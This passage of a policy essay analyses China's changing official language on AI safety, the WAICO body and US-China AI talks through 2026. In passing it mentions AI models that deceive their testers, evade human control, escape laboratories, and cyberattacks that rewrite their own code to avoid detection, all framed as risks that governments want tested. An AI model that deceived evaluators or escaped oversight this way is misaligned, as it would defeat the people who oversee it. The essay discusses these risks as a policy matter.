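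The Action Plan of July 2025 has more practical detail. Its 13 proposals include mutually recognised safety tests, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). The plan names no agency to carry them out. It was also issued by the World AI Conference in its own name, not the central government's, so no ministry is accountable for it.

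At the same conference, Li Qiang proposed a world body for AI cooperation. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it a year later, on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's Shanghai speech, according to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) by CEIAS, a European research institute. The organisation, known as WAICO, has its headquarters in Shanghai and is independent of the United Nations, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) names eight of the founders: Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. CEIAS describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries that seldom includes Russia.

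When China first announced its plan for WAICO, it gave the organization three goals: cooperating on innovation, narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinating governance to make AI beneficial. Only the third clearly leaves room for safety work.

### Talks with the United States

American officials first had to persuade China to discuss AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing initially gave them "the cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. It became willing to talk after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose.

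Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) calls this the first meeting of its kind. An essay by Karman Lucero for Project Syndicate describes a less harmonious meeting, in which the Americans complained only about China's misuse of AI. The two countries reached the understanding on nuclear weapons later that year, and then the talks stopped for two years.

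During the gap, China took the more cautious public position. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu asked major powers to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons and to stop terrorists from misusing AI. Concordia AI contrasts this with the remarks of the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who told the same meeting that the United States would "totally reject" centralised global control of AI. A few weeks later Xi told Trump that AI offered good prospects for cooperation, but the American side did not acknowledge that the subject had come up.

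Gewirtz attributes Washington's change of mind in spring 2026 to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed American officials. At the Beijing summit of 13–15 May, the two leaders agreed to open a government dialogue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* presents this as the likely end of the freeze. The Chinese announcement was very general. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on AI serving civilisation and common well-being. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower purpose, keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk as the summit began that the Americans seemed to be the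 ones pushing the subject. If so, the agreement is poor evidence that Chinese officials had become more worried.

Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the US and Chinese leaders added a channel for AI incidents in Washington in September and scheduled the next talks for November. The Chinese statement said that AI "must be kept under human control", and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) connects these words to the nuclear understanding of 2024. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed on that term, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry kept to "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

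The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech before the November meeting in which Bessent promised an exchange of testing methods and a direct alert channel. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this, so the commitment rests on Bessent's account alone.

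Neither government appears to have published a record of a separate working session that month. On 24 November Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China already sets such requirements for forbidden content, but not for dangerous capabilities.

### "Out of control" and "threat narratives"

In mid-September, ten days before the Washington summit, the Foreign Ministry took two positions on AI risk that look contradictory. Reporters asked Guo about American researchers who had warned that AI might kill everyone. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. According to ETV Bharat, Guo replied that it was all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no country or company could find solutions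 alone.

When asked at about the same time whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, he said "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make cooperation harder. Mint reports this as China dismissing American warnings about AI as fearmongering, but the question was about the threat from China, not from AI itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had raised both subjects together, warning of AI's dangers and asking for restrictions on chip exports that would keep China behind. The *Global Times* called his plan to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion", but a government can reject the restrictions and still accept the warning.

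Guo's remark is weak evidence of new alarm, because it closely follows the sentence in Xi's Shanghai speech on improving measures against loss of control. It was also easy to sound responsible at that moment, because Trump had compared worries about AI to a "global warming scam" the day before. A government could have given Guo's answer because it feared runaway AI or only because it wanted credit for prudence.

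### Four explanations

Commentators often give four explanations for the change in official language. The explanations are compatible, but each leads to a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | What should be true if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Chinese models neared the frontier | Concern rises as Chinese models improve, and the state examines what they can do |
| The Party fears for its political security | Officials rank hostile propaganda and foreign spying above machines that misbehave |
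| Safety language wins standing abroad | Officials speak more strongly to foreigners than to Chinese readers |
| Officials want to keep know-how at home | Limits apply at the border and leave domestic use alone |

Texts written for Chinese readers are the best check on whether diplomacy explains the shift, because officials and scholars gain little abroad from what they write in a Party newspaper or a technical appendix.

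### Have the risks become China's own?

Xiaomeng Lu argues in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Lu says decision-makers took the subject more seriously as the models approached the frontier.

Company behaviour fits this well. Z.ai delayed the release of its weights, and Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, only after their models had become good at hacking. CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026, three months after ranking the risk low. Sheehan's contacts describe a similar progression among officials. In September 2025, people involved in the second edition of TC260's framework told him that misuse and loss of control were on the agenda, but that "we don't know what we think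 about it".

The early dates fit this explanation less well. Xi's initiative called for human control of AI in October 2023, when Chinese models were clearly behind. The incidents that preceded the strongest language in 2026 were also mostly American, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Sheehan heard conflicting accounts of how officials reacted to Mythos: some thought it was one more cyber problem, while others seemed badly shaken.

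Chinese officials may therefore have become worried because foreign models showed what was possible, whether or not Chinese models could do the same. Fear of foreign models should lead to better defences, while fear of Chinese ones should lead to tests and limits on Chinese developers. An essay by the computer scientist Han Honggui in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, supports the first explanation. Han describes AI attacks that change their code to avoid detection and spread from one compromised machine to others. Concordia AI notes that his proposals focus on using AI to defend networks and include little on stopping its misuse. China's binding rules also still lack a test for dangerous capabilities, which fear of Chinese models would probably have produced eventually.

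Lu's explanation also includes motives other than danger. She says that to be a credible global leader, China must engage with concerns that other countries share, and that its leaders have more reason to do so where they want foreigners to adopt Chinese models. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

### Political security

Lucero wrote in 2024 that the Chinese government was concerned mainly with politics, control of the narrative and power, and less with the technology. Chen Yixin's article on six AI risks is the clearest support for this view in a text written for Chinese readers. It lists hostile propaganda first and does not mention machines escaping control. The generative AI standard's list of forbidden content is also strong evidence, because companies have to act on it.

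However, political security was already the regulators' priority in 2022, so it can't by itself explain why their language changed later. Sheehan's division of China's handling of a new technology into three phases, "control, harness, govern", may explain the sequence. With AI, regulators spent 2021 to 2023 dealing with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, which all threatened control of information. Once regulators felt secure, the government turned to spreading AI through the economy. The 2026 rules on AI companions begin the last phase, which deals with effects on society. Gewirtz sees a precedent in the state's treatment of internet companies. It left them largely alone as long as they censored, then cracked down when it discovered financial and social risks.

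On this account, political control came first and freed officials to consider other dangers. The agent policy of May 2026 supports this, since the "behavioural loss of control" it refers to has little to do with propaganda. So does an interview with Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. Li accuses the United States of "cognitive warfare", much as Chen does, but she also names two global dangers: loss of control over advanced, self-learning AI and misjudgement between great powers.

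Sheehan suggested, calling the idea "half-baked", that China worries less than the United States about biological or chemical attacks with AI because it does not see foreign terrorists as a major threat. Gewirtz disagreed, saying the Party plans obsessively for the worst case and more likely doubts that AI adds much to existing weapons. Convincing test results could change official policy quickly if Gewirtz is right, but might not if Sheehan is.

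### Standing abroad

Some of the evidence shows officials speaking more strongly to foreigners than at home. China's warnings about terrorists appear in Xi's 2023 initiative and Ma's speech at the United Nations. Tsinghua University's security research centre, CISS, reports that the chair's statement from the 2026 Shanghai conference also includes them. No domestic AI rule requires developers to test whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon. Domestic coverage of the Washington summit was also milder than the diplomacy. A Chinese-language commentary published by China Economic Net on 1 October 2026 welcomes the new dialogue and lists the risks as false information, privacy leaks, biased algorithms and malicious misuse. It says AI must stay under human control but does not describe how people might lose that control.

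Other texts suggest that officials were not mainly seeking foreign approval. TC260's 2025 framework, which Sheehan and Singer considered mainly domestic, described how extremists could use AI to build weapons. The CAC wrote about loss of control over agents in May 2026, two months before Xi used the term in Shanghai. Officials who mainly wanted foreign approval would have had little reason to use the term first in guidance on Chinese software.

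Developing countries' governments mostly want access to AI, which further weakens the idea that safety language wins them over. When ministers from more than 30 countries and organisations met in Shanghai in July 2025, the published summary emphasised cooperation and access to AI and gave little space to risk. Xi's concrete offers a year later were training places and application centres. Kendra Schaefer describes WAICO as a bet that countries unable to afford American models and tired of following others' rules will find a Shanghai alternative attractive. She notes that China's earlier organisations for governing technology have had little success, and wants to see a wider range of members before calling this one a success. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) also treats the organisation as part of a bid for leadership.

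Johanna Costigan thinks the promise of access matters to countries without their own frontier laboratories, but doubts that China would put respect for other cultures above its politics. She gives the example of Taiwan's project to build a language model on local data and minority languages, which Beijing would hardly support. These arguments concern access and sovereignty, whereas safety language probably does more for China's reputation among scientists and in richer countries. As an example of that audience, Lu cites the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who asked the UN for binding red lines.

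### Keeping know-how at home

Rebecca Arcesati raised this possibility in July 2026, when limits on foreign access to Chinese models had appeared only in press reports. The export controls proposed in October fit it well, since they would restrict sales of frontier models but not their use in China. The blocked sale of Manus also fits.

Officials have also kept foreign technology out. Gewirtz says regulators stopped Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted because they feared giving the United States leverage. Avoiding dependence goes beyond preventing leaks, but it is part of the same policy of self-reliance.

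The wish to keep technology in China does not explain the wider shift well, though. Warnings about loss of control and work on the agent standard came months before the proposed controls. Rules that stop a chatbot from manipulating a lonely user, or require an agent to ask before it acts, do nothing to keep technology in the country. And a government determined to prevent leaks would probably not offer automatic licences for open releases. AI Safety in China headlined its October issue on the controls "not the end of open weight".

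Each explanation best fits a different part of the state. Technical drafters at TC260 write about models that deceive their testers, the state security minister about hostile forces, diplomats about human control and developing countries, and the commerce ministry about exports. Their jobs partly explain these differences, but the differences still make it doubtful that the Chinese state changed its position for a single reason. They also mean that foreign negotiators will hear different concerns depending on whom Beijing sends.

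### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes cooperation that does not depend on knowing the other side's motives. Each country would keep developing AI and reduce its risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help both do this better, without requiring them to adopt the same rules.

The main subject would be how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies test for such risks far less than American ones because they focus on complying with Chinese regulation. Americans could in turn learn how Chinese regulators register models and involve industry in writing standards, without copying the censorship.

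Talks would also let each government judge how well the other understands a risk. American officials don't have to believe a Chinese counterpart who says his government takes a danger seriously, but his answers to detailed questions should show whether anyone there has thought about it. Without such information, each side is likely to assume the other is ignoring safety to win. Sheehan opposes trading safety measures for looser chip controls and would walk away from talks if that were all China wanted. He concedes that his approach may not be enough if the technology advances quickly.

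Most of the published objections are to US-China talks in general. They apply to his proposal to different degrees.

The most technical one is that learning to test for a dangerous ability can help a rival build it. Sheehan accepts this and suggests sharing only techniques that improve safety much more than capability. His example is a method that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure either figure reliably, so officials would have to use their judgement, and cautious ones might share very little.

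A second group doubts that the US and China can cooperate much further. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the limit. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep racing. He still thinks talks could build confidence. In a survey in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, specialists in US-China relations gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. People involved in unofficial dialogues, who know the subject well but also have a stake in such dialogues, were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

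The dispute over chips may be hard to keep out of the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent, who leads the talks for the US, says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese officials may question why the US would help make their models safer.

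War on the Rocks points out that the September arrangements include no enforcement or verification. This objection is weaker against Sheehan's argument, since he does not expect binding agreements. It matters more if one country's self-interest does not cover a danger that the other cares about. If China were concerned mainly with propaganda and hacking, it would have no reason of its own to test for pathogen design, so parallel efforts would leave that danger untested in China.

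The incident channel will test the approach on a small scale. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two governments would need to agree on when to notify each other. China's main AI measures do not specifically require developers to report an agent that escapes from a laboratory, and TC260's guide on AI emergencies is voluntary.
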